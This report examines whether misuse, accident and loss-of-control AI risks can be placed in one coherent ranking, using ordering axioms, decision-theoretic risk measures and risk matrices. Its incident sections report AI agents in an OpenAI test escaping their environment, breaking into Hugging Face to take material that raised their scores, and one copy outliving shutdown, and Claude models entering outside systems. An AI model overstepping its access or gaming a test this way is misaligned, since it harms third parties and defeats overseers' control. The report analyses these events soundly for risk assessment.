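# Whether Unlike AI Risks Can Be Ranked in One Coherent Order

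## What a ranking of AI risks ranks

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm in very different ways. A criminal can use a chatbot to write malware, a diagnostic system can miss a tumour, and many researchers worry about future AI systems that pursue their own goals and that people can no longer stop. Governments, companies and research bodies often rank such risks in a single list, from most to least serious. Any such list depends on one relation, "at least as serious as", which compares two risks at a time.

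A ranking is coherent, in the sense used here, when this relation satisfies certain axioms, chiefly that it holds in at least one direction between any two risks and that it never runs in a circle. A coherent ranking can still be useless, as it would be if someone ranked AI risks alphabetically by name. A thoughtful official, meanwhile, may make a series of defensible judgements that together break an axiom. Testing a ranking against the axioms requires knowing what its entries are and what question it is meant to answer.

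### Risks, harms and three categories

A harm is damage to someone or something. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) includes physical, emotional, financial and environmental harm, and loss of autonomy. A risk is a set of possible harmful outcomes and their probabilities, which people may know only within a range. Chin also borrows the idea of a hazard, a potential source of harm, from safety engineering. For example, a model with knowledge useful for biological weapons is a hazard, the release of a pathogen is an event, and mass injury and death are its consequences. The same model might help with medical research, so describing a risk requires specifying what could happen and how likely it is, not just that the model exists.

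Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes using AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports steep growth in such incidents, particularly cyberattacks and "nudification", the use of AI to turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Making such a picture of a colleague to humiliate her is a plain case of misuse.

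An accident is unintended harm from AI failure. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic found that its Claude models had entered the live systems of three outside organisations during security tests. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology.

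Loss of control is harm from AI systems that people cannot correct. In the clearest case, which is still hypothetical, a system copies itself to computers its developer cannot reach and keeps running after the developer tries to shut it down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which uses evidence published before December 2025, describes the likelihood, nature and timing of loss of control as uncertain and finds no immediate risk of it from the systems of that time. By August 2026, IST had placed several incidents, including Anthropic's misconfigured tests, at Level 2 of a loss-of-control scale that runs from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental compromise of control mechanisms).

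### Where the categories overlap

The same event can be an accident and, on IST's scale, an early stage of loss of control. Misuse and accident differ by intent, whereas loss of control depends on whether people can still correct the system, whatever anyone intended. Deliberately releasing a system that nobody can then stop would be both misuse and loss of control.

Even written descriptions of AI risks often leave intent unclear. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,612 risks from 65 earlier classifications and sorted them by cause. The original documents presented 34% of the risks as intentional and 35% as unintentional, and did not clearly state intent for the remaining 31%. Chin treats intent as only one of seven dimensions of a risk. Two others are whether the danger comes from a model's competence or its failures, and whether the harm spreads to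 people who had no part in the activity. This report treats accident and loss of control as separate categories, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts reliability failures and loss of control together under "malfunctions".

Entries in a ranking of AI risks can overlap. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks, including "weapons & cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". The first covers harm that requires a human to use AI as a weapon, while the second covers harm that could come about through misuse, misalignment (a system's pursuit of goals that conflict with human ones) or accident. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone synthesise a bioweapon plausibly fits both. In Chin's terms, the capability is a hazard and the attack is one path from that hazard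 to harm, so one entry partly contains the other. Ranking the two against each other therefore partly compares a risk with itself, and a list that includes both counts some of the same possible deaths twice.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, is a harder case because people who agree on most of the facts still disagree about how to categorize it. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on AI agents, systems that carry out long series of actions without human approval for each one. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, recounts how the agents used a previously unknown flaw in a service for downloading approved software to break into other OpenAI systems and reach the open internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, broke in, and took information that raised their scores.

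Observers told Booth that this was the first real-world case of the loss of control that researchers had long feared, and IST stresses that nobody had specifically authorised the agents' actions. The security professor Alan Woodward rejects that language in Stokel-Walker (2026), *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, saying "It's not gone rogue." He thinks the agent did what its operators had asked and cheated on the way. The programmer Willison (2026) instead calls it an "accidental attack" in the title of *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI itself concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

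Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, make the fullest case against the loss-of-control reading. They attribute the incident to conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards and find no evidence that the agents were uncontrollable. Their chronology partly supports them. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and OpenAI staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5 another alert showed that the agents had gained administrator-level access to an internal tool. OpenAI applied partial fixes and resumed the test on July 7, and the attack on Hugging Face began on July 10. People who could have stopped the agents chose not to, which looks more like an accident than a system beyond correction. But the ability to correct a system is of little use if nobody notices the problem, and OpenAI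 confirmed its models' part in the attack only on July 20, a week after the intrusion ended. On July 29 it found one last copy still running, four days after it had stopped training and inference. Nguyen and colleagues are also arguing for corporate accountability. They rely largely on OpenAI's own disclosures and note signs that the public record is incomplete.

On the definitions given here, "accident" seems to fit the break-in slightly better than "loss of control". The choice matters to anyone who estimates probabilities from past events, because an analyst who files the break-in under one category has a reason to raise the estimated chance of further events in that category. Two analysts who agree about everything that happened in July could therefore rank the risks differently.

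### An invented example

People disagree about how to categorize real AI risks and how probable they are, so the simple example below uses invented figures to test the logic of a ranking. Each risk has one possible harmful outcome over the same period, deaths are the only harm, and no death is counted under two risks.

| Risk | Category | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
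| M | Misuse | 2% | 1 million | 20,000 |
| A | Accident | 50% | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| L | Loss of control | Between 0.01% and 1% | 100 million | Between 10,000 and 1,000,000 |

Expected deaths are the chance of an event multiplied by the number of deaths it would cause. For M, 2% of 1 million is 20,000. The chance of L is given as a hundredfold range, from 0.01% to 1%, because the evidence doesn't support any single figure within it.

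Limiting a list to "catastrophic" risks can exclude some before anyone ranks them. Chin gives several million deaths as an example of a catastrophic risk, and Saeri and colleagues set one of their thresholds at more than 1 million deaths. L meets both standards, but M, at exactly 1 million deaths, and A, at far fewer, meet neither. An agency that ranks only catastrophic risks would therefore leave out M, even though M's expected deaths may be twice those of L.

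### Three questions that one list can mix

People who call one AI risk "bigger" than another may be answering any of three questions, and M, A and L rank differently under each.

A ranking can order risks by how bad their outcomes would be, ignoring probability. A hundred million deaths are worse than a million, and a million are worse than ten thousand, so the order is L, M, A. Someone who says that nothing compares with losing control of AI may mean only that its outcome would be the worst.

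One way to compare how serious risks are, taking probability into account, is by expected deaths. By this measure, M ranks above A, and so does L, since even the lowest figure for L is twice the figure for A. M and L can't be ranked this way because the expected deaths from L could be anywhere from half to fifty times those from M, depending on where the true probability of L lies in its range. People may also reasonably dispute whether expected deaths are the right way to combine probability with harm. In this report, "at least as serious" refers to seriousness with probability taken into account.

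Which risk should get the next unit of effort depends on how much that effort would change. Suppose 10 million dollars could cut either the chance of A from 50% to 10% or the chance of M from 2% to 1.9%. Spending it on A would prevent 4,000 expected deaths, and spending it on M would prevent 1,000. A is the better use of the money, although M has the worse outcome and the higher expected toll. If the same money could instead cut the chance of L by a tenth, it would prevent between 1,000 and 100,000 expected deaths, which is between a quarter of and 25 times the 4,000 prevented by spending it on A.

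Standard advice can treat these questions as one. Under the international risk-management standard ISO 31000, as Saeri and colleagues summarise it, organisations should prioritise risks by likelihood-weighted impact and then allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. In the example, an organisation that followed this advice would spend four times as much on M as on A, even if most of the money for M achieved almost nothing. The rule works well only where a risk's size is a fair guide to how far spending can reduce it.

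Changing the question can change the order in practice too. When Saeri and colleagues asked their experts for their top three concerns instead of severity ratings, overreliance on AI ranked 8th of 24 risks, compared with 20th by severity. Part of that gap may come from who answered, since the experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise but could name any risk as a concern. The two positions contradict each other only if both lists are meant to answer the same question.

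### Why anyone needs an order

People usually rank risks because resources are scarce. Saeri and colleagues cite the risk-management framework of the US standards agency NIST, which notes that organisations must triage because their resources are finite and risks vary in severity. Staff and regulatory attention are limited too. If a government institute has one free team of specialists, it can set them to test safeguards against bioweapons or to study how agents escape from test environments, but the team can't spend the same hours on both. Developers face a related choice when they decide whether to release a model. Each of these decisions requires some judgement about the options at hand, which often fall in different categories, but none requires a complete ranking of AI risks.

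Much work can go ahead without such a judgement. Casper and colleagues set research priorities separately for each area. For biological and chemical security they recommend, among other things, screening orders for synthetic DNA; for child safety, filters that keep abuse material out of training data; and for loss of control, tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. Their agenda does not rank these measures across areas. If different people with separate budgets do the work, they may never need an overall ranking.

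Fixed limits are another way to act without ranking. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to report a safety incident if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An official applying that rule compares each incident with a threshold, not with other incidents. The difficulty then is choosing the threshold. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal think tank, complained to Booth that the bar is so high that companies will report only the most serious incidents, and the law did not require OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in.

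A regulator could go further and set a separate limit for each category. Suppose it tolerated at most a 1% chance of a million deaths from misuse and at most a 0.1% chance of 100 million deaths from loss of control. M would exceed its limit, and L might, since 0.1% lies inside its range. The regulator could order work on M and call for better evidence on L without deciding which was more serious. Separate limits would be insufficient only if the budget could not cover both, because they set how much of each risk is acceptable but not which excess to reduce first.

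## The axioms of a complete ranking

Let X, Y and Z be any risks, and let X ≽ Y mean that X is at least as serious as Y. A complete ranking satisfies three axioms.

| Axiom | Formal statement | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | X ≽ X for every X | Every risk is at least as serious as itself |
| Completeness | For all X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X | Of any two risks, at least one is at least as serious as the other |
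| Transitivity | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z | The relation carries along a chain |

Completeness implies reflexivity, because X and Y may be the same risk. A ranking needs a separate reflexivity axiom only if it leaves some pairs unranked.

X is strictly more serious than Y, written X ≻ Y, when X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X doesn't. X and Y tie, written X ~ Y, when both hold. Strict ranking is also transitive. Suppose X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z. The transitivity of ≽ gives X ≽ Z. If Z ≽ X also held, it would combine with X ≽ Y to give Z ≽ Y, which contradicts Y ≻ Z. So X ≻ Z, and strict comparisons can never form a cycle.

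Testing M, A and L against these axioms requires a rule for when one risk is at least as serious as another. One such rule is that X ≽ Y when X's expected deaths are at least as high as Y's at every probability the evidence allows. Reflexivity holds because L's expected deaths at any given probability equal themselves. It would fail under a rule that required X's lowest estimate to be at least as high as Y's highest, because L's lowest estimate is 10,000 and its highest is 1,000,000. Completeness fails under the original rule. M ≽ A and L ≽ A both hold, but neither M ≽ L nor L ≽ M does, because L's range of expected deaths extends both below and above M's figure. Transitivity holds for any set of risks, because if X's expected deaths are at least as high as Y's at every probability the evidence allows, and Y's are at least as high as Z's, then X's are at least as high as Z's at every such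 probability.

### Ties and unranked pairs

A relation that is complete and transitive is a weak order. The rule just applied to M, A and L gives only a partial order, which is transitive but may leave pairs unranked. Formal work on risk usually assumes a weak order. *Risk as a primitive* (Brachinger and Weber, 1997), a survey of ways to measure how risky people think something is, does so almost throughout. It drops completeness only for cases where the exact probabilities are unknown. Its example is an urn of 90 balls, 30 of them red and the rest black or yellow in unknown proportion, so the chance of drawing black could be anywhere from 0 to two thirds. The chance of L is uncertain in the same way.

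An unranked pair is easily mistaken for a tie, but a slight increase in one risk breaks a tie and can leave an unranked pair unranked. Suppose new evidence fixed the chance of L at exactly 0.02%. L and M would then tie at 20,000 expected deaths. If the chance of M rose from 2% to 2.1%, its expected deaths would rise to 21,000, making it strictly more serious than L. Without the new evidence, the same increase would leave the two unranked, because 21,000 is still within L's range of 10,000 to 1,000,000.

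Recording an unranked pair as a tie can therefore break transitivity. Neither M nor M+, the slightly likelier version of M, is ranked against L. If an analyst recorded both pairs as ties, transitivity would make M and M+ equal, although M+ has more expected deaths. A risk register that offers only "higher", "lower" and "the same" forces this error on anyone who can't order two of its entries.

### Axioms that give a ranking content

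The three axioms constrain only the form of a ranking. Sorting risks alphabetically satisfies all of them, because any two different names have an alphabetical order and that order is never circular. It puts accident first, then loss of control, then misuse, so A ranks highest even though M and L each have more expected deaths. All 13 possible weak orders of three risks, including those with ties, satisfy the axioms, but only three of them place both M and L above A.

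Monotonicity requires that making a harm more likely or more severe never makes a risk less serious. This rules out many senseless orders, such as alphabetical order, which would place "attack on a clinic", which might kill ten people, above "attack on a water supply", which is equally likely and might kill ten thousand. In the 1980s the decision theorist Peter Fishburn built a theory of risk partly on this idea. As Brachinger and Weber describe it, he represented a risk by the chance of any loss and the distribution of losses if one occurs. Risk increases when a loss becomes more likely and the distribution stays the same, or when the losses become worse.

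Monotonicity can't order M, A and L, because in every pair the likelier risk is the less deadly one. Ranking them requires some trade-off between probability and size. With further axioms, Fishburn derived a family of measures that includes the chance of a loss multiplied by its size to the power k, where k is greater than 0. When k is 1, this is expected deaths. The table shows what happens at other values.

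| k | M | A | L | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 20 | 50 | 1 to 100 | A above M; L unranked against both |
| 1 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 to 1 million | M and L above A; M and L unranked |
| 2 | 20 billion | 50 million | 1 trillion to 100 trillion | L, then M, then A |

Every row satisfies monotonicity, but A outranks M in one row and comes last in the others. Two officials could accept every figure in the example and every axiom so far and still disagree about whether M is more serious than A, because they choose different values of k.

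Another substantive axiom is independence from a common added risk. If X ≽ Y, then X together with Z is at least as serious as Y together with Z, where Z is a separate risk whose probability doesn't depend on X or Y. Ranking by expected deaths satisfies this axiom, since adding 5,000 expected deaths to both sides leaves the difference unchanged. The axiom is much less attractive when harms interact. Suppose Z is a software failure that closes hospitals. An engineered pandemic would kill more people while the hospitals were shut, but a building collapse that killed its victims instantly would not. Someone could reasonably rank the pandemic below the collapse when considering each alone, and above it when the hospitals may also close.

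### Pollatsek and Tversky's theory

In 1970 the psychologists Alexander Pollatsek and Amos Tversky used axioms of both kinds to derive a formula for risk. Schaefer (1978), in *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About "Risk"?*, goes through their system one axiom at a time. The system concerns gambles for money, and ≽ now means "at least as risky as". Playing two independent gambles X and Y together, written X ∘ Y, is a new gamble whose outcome is the sum of their outcomes. For example, two coin tosses for $10 each combine into a gamble with a one-quarter chance of winning $20 and a one-quarter chance of losing $20, which otherwise pays nothing.

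The theory begins with four axioms:

1. Weak order: the relation ≽ is complete and transitive over all the gambles.
2. Cancellation: X ≽ Y exactly when X ∘ Z ≽ Y ∘ Z. This is independence from a common added risk, and it applies in both directions, so removing a shared gamble doesn't change the order either.
3. Solvability: roughly, the set of gambles is rich enough that some gamble makes up the difference in risk between two others.
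4. The Archimedean axiom: roughly, enough repetitions of a small difference in risk will exceed any larger one, so no gamble is infinitely riskier than another.

Schaefer regards solvability and the Archimedean axiom as technical conditions that no experiment can check, but experiments can test whether people's judgements satisfy weak order and cancellation.

If all four axioms hold, each gamble X can be assigned a number R(X) such that X ≽ Y exactly when R(X) is at least R(Y), and R(X ∘ Y) = R(X) + R(Y). R is unique except for its unit, just as length can be measured in metres or feet. Playing gambles together adds their R values, as laying rods end to end adds their lengths, but unlike length, R can be negative.

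Pollatsek and Tversky then add three more axioms. Positivity requires that adding a sure gain to a gamble makes it less risky. A scaling axiom, restricted to gambles with an expected value of zero, requires that multiplying all the stakes by the same number above 1 makes a gamble riskier and leaves the order of any two gambles unchanged. Continuity is another technical condition. Together the seven axioms yield a single formula:

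R = θ · variance − (1 − θ) · expectation

Expectation is the average outcome, weighted by probability, and variance is the average squared distance from that average. The number θ lies between 0 and 1 and differs from person to person. It can be found from a single judgement that two gambles are equally risky. For example, if someone judges a coin toss that wins or loses $10 to be exactly as risky as one that wins $30 or loses $10, their θ is 1/31.

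The formula makes sense because R must add when someone plays independent gambles together, as expectations and variances do. The third moment, which measures skewness, also adds, but it grows with the cube of the stakes, while variance grows with the square. A measure that combined variance with the third moment could therefore reverse the order of two gambles when the stakes rose, which the scaling axiom forbids.

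Schaefer's example shows why R can be negative. Most people judge a coin toss that wins or loses $200 riskier than one that wins $300 or loses $100. The second gamble is the first plus a sure $100. With θ at 0.01, the formula gives 400 for the first gamble and 301 for the second, so the sure $100 must have a risk of −99. Schaefer finds negative risk unappealing, although none of the axioms behind it seems really counter-intuitive to him.

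### Why the theory needs a common unit

Combining two gambles means adding their outcomes. Deaths can be added just as dollars can, so the formula can rank M, A and L if each death counts as a loss of 1. L then outranks M across its whole range whenever θ is above about one in a hundred million, because L's variance is so much larger. If the unit is a million deaths instead, the cut-off rises to about one in a hundred. A value of θ is therefore meaningful only for a stated unit.

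Most real lists of AI risks have no such unit. For an app that makes fake nude pictures of real people, the possible outcomes might be numbers of people humiliated. Combining this risk with M would mean adding humiliations to deaths. An analyst could total the two harms separately, but the formula needs the expectation and variance of one quantity. Completeness would also require ranking every pair of these two-part totals, including a few deaths against a very large number of humiliations. That ranking needs an exchange rate between the two harms, which the axioms don't provide. Money gambles don't have this problem because every outcome is already in dollars.

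Money is just as central to a different idea with a similar name. In *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath define the risk of a financial position as the amount of cash its holder must add to make it acceptable. They call a measure coherent if it satisfies four axioms. A position that never does worse than another needs no more cash than the other. Adding $100 in cash lowers the requirement by $100. Doubling a position doubles the requirement. Two positions held together need no more cash than the total they need separately.

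A measure can violate these axioms and still rank risks coherently in the sense used here. Variance violates the doubling axiom, since doubling the stakes quadruples it, but ranking gambles by variance is complete and transitive. The axiom about adding cash has no meaning for deaths or humiliation unless someone has put a price on them.

### What experiments found

Pollatsek and Tversky's formula soon ran into trouble. Luce and Weber (1986), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Conjoint, Expected Risk*, recount how Coombs and Bowen changed the skewness of gambles, the lopsidedness of their outcomes, while holding expectation and variance fixed. Judged risk changed systematically with skewness, which the formula doesn't allow. Brachinger and Weber give three gambles that show the problem:

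- an even chance of winning or losing $10;
- a 20% chance of winning $20 and an 80% chance of losing $5;
- an 80% chance of winning $5 and a 20% chance of losing $20.

All three gambles have an expected value of zero and a variance of 100, so the formula gives them the same risk for any θ. But people consistently judged one or the other of the lopsided gambles riskier than the even one.

Schaefer reports that Pollatsek and Tversky had already seen that skewness was a problem and suggested that the theory might have to cover only symmetric gambles. Among AI risks, that restriction would keep A, an even chance of 10,000 deaths or none, but exclude M, L and almost any rare catastrophe. Coombs and Bowen also found that the judged risk of two gambles played together was not the sum of their separate risks. If so, at least one of the theory's first four axioms fails for the people they tested.

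In 1980 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce started instead from what happens to risk when every stake is multiplied by the same number. He assumed that this either adds an amount to the risk or multiplies the risk by a factor, and that the amount or factor depends only on the multiplier. He also considered two ways of reducing a gamble to a single number, by transforming either its probabilities (strictly, its probability density f) or its outcomes x before adding everything up. Combining the two assumptions with the two methods gives four measures, in which E is an average and A and B, with their subscripts, are constants.

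| Effect of larger stakes | What the measure transforms | Measure of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Adds an amount | Probabilities | −A ∫ f log f dx + B |
| Multiplies by a factor | Probabilities | A ∫ f^(1−k) dx |
| Adds an amount | Outcomes | B₁ · chance of gain + B₂ · chance of loss + A · E(log of the size of x) |
| Multiplies by a factor | Outcomes | A₁ · (sum of gain^k × probability) + A₂ · (sum of loss^k × probability) |

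Both measures that transform probabilities depend only on the shape of the distribution, so they would not change if every possible death toll rose by a million. This is a gross failure of monotonicity. Weber (1988) notes, citing three studies, that adding a constant to all the outcomes of a gamble does change people's judgements. The logarithmic measure is defective because it falls towards minus infinity as the stakes shrink to nothing. The remaining measure, built on powers of outcomes, ranks risks with a single possible loss in the same way as Fishburn's chance of loss times loss to the power k, so it also does not settle whether M outranks A.

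Luce and Weber extended this last measure by counting the chances of gaining, losing and breaking even separately from the amounts. Ten students rated the risk of 30 gambles on four occasions. The new measure accounted for between 45% and 82% of the variation in each student's ratings, compared with 34% to 72% for Pollatsek and Tversky's formula. Some of that advantage is to be expected, because the new measure had six adjustable constants in this test and the older one had two. The stakes were small, ranging from a loss of $8.40 to a gain of $8.40.

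The chance of losing seems to matter in its own right. In *Relation of perceived risk to preferences among gambles*, 47 undergraduates compared pairs of gambles with roughly equal expectations and variances, and the probability of losing had the most influence on which gamble they judged riskier. Someone who judged AI risks mainly this way would rank A, with its 50% chance of harm, as the riskiest.

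The ordering axioms have held up better in experiments than the formulas. Schaefer reports that Coombs and Huang tested 28 people and found hardly any intransitive judgements. When they widened the spread of a gamble without changing its expectation, 20 of the 28 judged it riskier, and when they added a constant to every outcome, 26 judged it less risky. Weber and Bottom also found that risk judgements were transitive in *An empirical evaluation of the transitivity, monotonicity, accounting, and conjoint axioms*. Brachinger and Weber describe studies in which people gave remarkably similar ratings when they judged the same gambles again two weeks later.

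This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to rank AI risks, but gambles for a few dollars are about the easiest case. Every outcome can be measured in money, so a person who simply prefers to lose less is most of the way to a consistent order. Nothing comparable keeps judgements consistent when one risk threatens lives and another threatens privacy or personal autonomy.

The evidence on independence is more mixed. Barron asked 13 people to rank 27 gambles that varied in spread, expectation and number of repetitions. Schaefer reports that their rankings were similar, with a coefficient of agreement of 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. But for most participants, the effect of one feature, especially the number of repetitions, depended on the levels of the others, which violates a simple form of independence.

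Other studies tested the expectation principle, under which the risk of a mixture of gambles is the average of their separate risks, weighted by probability. In one experiment by Aschenbrenner, 16 people ranked gambles consistently enough for a test, and 13 satisfied the principle's conditions. *Empirical investigation of some properties of the perceived riskiness of gambles* (Keller, Sarin and Weber, 1986) found violations using gambles adapted from a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, in which many people's choices conflict with expected utility. A third experiment, in Weber and Bottom's *Axiomatic measures of perceived risk*, also cast doubt on the principle. Brachinger and Weber add that people violate it less often when they judge risk than when they state preferences.

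Luce and Weber explain that such violations can arise when either of two assumptions fails. The first is the substitution principle, called "monotonicity" in the measurement literature, under which if X ≽ Y, then a chance p of X, with Z otherwise, is at least as risky as the same chance p of Y, with Z otherwise. The second is probability accounting, under which people treat a gamble in stages exactly like a single-stage gamble with the same outcomes and overall probabilities. When Weber and Bottom tested the two separately, substitution seemed to hold and probability accounting failed.

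Analysts often describe an AI risk as a pathway, a chain of events from hazard to harm. One report might describe M as a 2% chance of a million deaths, and another as a 10% chance that criminals obtain a dangerous model followed by a 20% chance that they succeed with it. Both descriptions give the same overall probability. If people judge AI risks as they judge gambles, they could rank M differently depending on which report they read, and each ranking could still be complete and transitive.

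People sometimes violate an axiom deliberately and would not correct the violation if someone pointed it out. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, asked people both which axioms they endorsed and which gambles they preferred, then let them revise any answers that conflicted. Where the pattern was clear enough to interpret, about 70% of violations were intentional and 30% were mistakes. The researchers could clearly classify only about half of their subjects, and 52% of those rejected the axioms as standards for their own choices. The study concerns choices between gambles, not ratings of risk, but a panel that breaks an axiom when it ranks AI risks may likewise be making a mistake, or its members may not accept the axiom.

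## The numbers an ordering permits

Lists of AI risks usually include numbers, such as a severity score, a rank from 1 to 24, or a product of likelihood and impact. A complete and transitive ranking justifies only some uses of these numbers.

### A score for every finite list

Take any finite list of risks with a relation ≽ that is complete and transitive. Give each risk X a score u(X), the number of risks on the list that X is at least as serious as, including X itself. Then X ≽ Y exactly when u(X) is at least u(Y). The proof has two halves:

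- Suppose X ≽ Y. By transitivity, X is at least as serious as everything that Y is at least as serious as, so X's count can't be lower than Y's.
- Suppose X ≽ Y fails. By completeness Y ≽ X, so Y's count includes everything in X's count. It also includes Y itself, which X's count leaves out, so Y's count is strictly higher.

Numbers that match a ranking in this way are an ordinal representation of it. If the order is L, M, A, then L scores 3, M scores 2 and A scores 1. Saeri and colleagues had experts rate 24 risks, which would score between 1 and 24, with tied risks getting the same score.

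Conversely, if numbers match a relation, the relation must be complete and transitive, because one of any two numbers is at least as large as the other and "at least as large as" is transitive. So misuse, accidents and loss of control are too different to put on one ordinal scale only if their differences make the ranking incomplete or intransitive.

Counting still produces scores when an axiom fails, but the scores are misleading. Expected deaths do not rank M against L, yet both have a count of 2, which looks like a tie. If three risks form a cycle, with X ≻ Y, Y ≻ Z and Z ≻ X, the count for each includes itself and one other, so all three score 2.

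### Infinitely many risks

A scoring rule for every possible risk has to cover infinitely many probabilities and death tolls, so a simple count may be infinite. If the risks can be listed as r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the rule can use weights instead. The nth risk gets a weight of 1/2ⁿ, and u(X) is the total weight of the risks that X is at least as serious as. This total never exceeds 1, and both halves of the proof work as before.

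Mathematicians call a set countable if its members can be listed as first, second, third and so on. The fractions are countable but the real numbers between 0 and 1 are not, so a rule that allows any probability needs a different argument. In the 1950s, the economist Gérard Debreu showed that a weak order has a real-valued representation exactly when there is a countable set of risks that contains, whenever X ≻ Y, a risk Z with X ≽ Z and Z ≽ Y.

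Debreu's best-known theorem uses continuity, a condition that is easier to check. Suppose a few numbers, such as a probability and a death toll, describe each risk. If the order is complete, transitive and continuous, then a continuous score exists that matches it. Continuity means that if every risk in a sequence is at least as serious as Y, and the sequence approaches X, then X is also at least as serious as Y, and the same goes for "at most as serious as". For example, ranking by expected deaths is continuous, and the score is the number of expected deaths.

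### An order that no score can represent

Some people think permanent loss of control matters more than any number of deaths. They might rank risks by p, the probability of permanent loss of control, and use d, expected deaths, only to break ties. This order is lexical, like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. It is complete and transitive, but if p can be any probability, no real-valued score represents it.

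To see why no score can represent this ordering, suppose that a score u did. At each probability p, consider a risk with 1,000 expected deaths and a risk with 2,000. The second is more serious, so u(p, 1,000) is less than u(p, 2,000), and the gap between them is an interval on the number line. Now take any higher probability q. Every risk at q outranks every risk at p, so the interval for q lies entirely above the interval for p. Since every interval contains a fraction and no two of these intervals overlap, each probability would have its own fraction. But there are uncountably many probabilities and only countably many fractions, so the score can't exist.

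Debreu's theorem doesn't apply because the order is not continuous. A risk with 1,000 expected deaths outranks one with 2,000 expected deaths and p at exactly 0.1% if its own p is even slightly above 0.1%. If its p falls to exactly 0.1%, the risk with 2,000 expected deaths ranks higher.

The result has limited practical importance, because any actual register is finite and a lexical ranking of its entries can be scored by counting. Rounding also removes the problem. If analysts state p in whole steps of 0.01%, they can score each risk as the number of steps plus d/(1 + d). A risk at 0.03% with 1,000 expected deaths then scores 3.999, just below a risk at 0.04% with none, which scores 4. No single formula can score every possible probability without rounding and keep the lexical order. None of this shows whether the lexical order is sensible.

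### What survives relabelling

Two ordinal scores represent the same order exactly when each is a strictly increasing relabelling of the other. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 for L, M and A therefore carry the same information as 100, 7 and 6, or as −1, −2 and −3.

This means a statement about ordinal scores is meaningful only if every increasing relabelling of the scores leaves its truth unchanged. "L is more serious than M" passes this test. "L is three times as serious as A" fails, since it is true when the scores are 3 and 1 but false when they are relabelled 100 and 6. "The gap between L and M equals the gap between M and A" also fails. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) sets out the same limits using the psychologist S. S. Stevens's types of scale. An ordinal scale supports only comparisons of order. Comparing differences requires an interval scale, such as temperature,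 and comparing ratios requires a ratio scale, such as weight. A cardinal scale for risks therefore needs more axioms than a weak order does.

People who compile risk registers often ignore these limits and multiply a likelihood score by a severity score. Suppose an analyst using five-point scales gives M a 2 for likelihood and a 4 for severity, and gives A a 5 and a 2. Which risk has the higher product depends on how the analyst numbers the levels, and Krisper lists both numberings used here among the common choices.

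| Numbering of the five levels | M | A | Higher product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on both scales | 2 × 4 = 8 | 5 × 2 = 10 | A |
| Severity renumbered 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 2 × 8 = 16 | 5 × 2 = 10 | M |
| Both renumbered 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 2 × 8 = 16 | 16 × 2 = 32 | A |

No rating changes between the rows. M remains the less likely and more severe risk throughout, yet the order reverses twice.

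If the scores stand for real amounts, their spacing has to come from those amounts. M's death toll is 100 times A's, but severity scores of 4 and 2 reduce that ratio to 2. A's probability is 25 times M's, and likelihood scores of 5 and 2 reduce that ratio to 2.5. Multiplication is legitimate if the analyst uses the deaths and probabilities themselves, as in the calculation of expected deaths.

The method of combining scores can change the order as well. Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, gives the example of two bioterrorism agents that an analyst scores from 1 to 6 on accessibility, transmissibility and virulence. One scores 3, 3 and 6, and the other scores 4 on all three. In words, with 3 and 4 as "medium" and 6 as "high", the agent with the 6 looks worse. By addition they tie at 12. By multiplication the agent with three 4s is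 worse, at 64 against 54. (Rozell prints 36 for the lower product, a slip that doesn't affect the order.)

### Cox's axioms for risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Its cells usually run from green, for acceptable risks, to red, for risks that need action. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Cox asked how well such tables agree with quantitative risk, which is probability times the size of the harm. He proposed three axioms, which the management blog Eight to Late summarised in *Visualising content and context using issue maps* (2009).

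| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Weak consistency | Every risk in a red cell is quantitatively higher than every risk in a green cell |
| Betweenness | A small change in probability or impact never moves a risk straight from green to red, or back |
| Consistent colouring | As far as possible, risks of the same quantitative size have the same colour |

Weak consistency rules out any matrix in which a red cell shares an edge with a green one. Suppose two such cells meet at a 20% chance, with red on the likelier side, and both cover a range from 1,000 to 10,000 deaths. A 21% chance of 1,000 deaths would be red and a 19% chance of 10,000 deaths would be green, although the first has 210 expected deaths and the second has 1,900. Betweenness then excludes any two-by-two matrix with a green bottom corner and a red opposite top corner, because a small step through the centre goes from green to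 red without passing through an intermediate colour.

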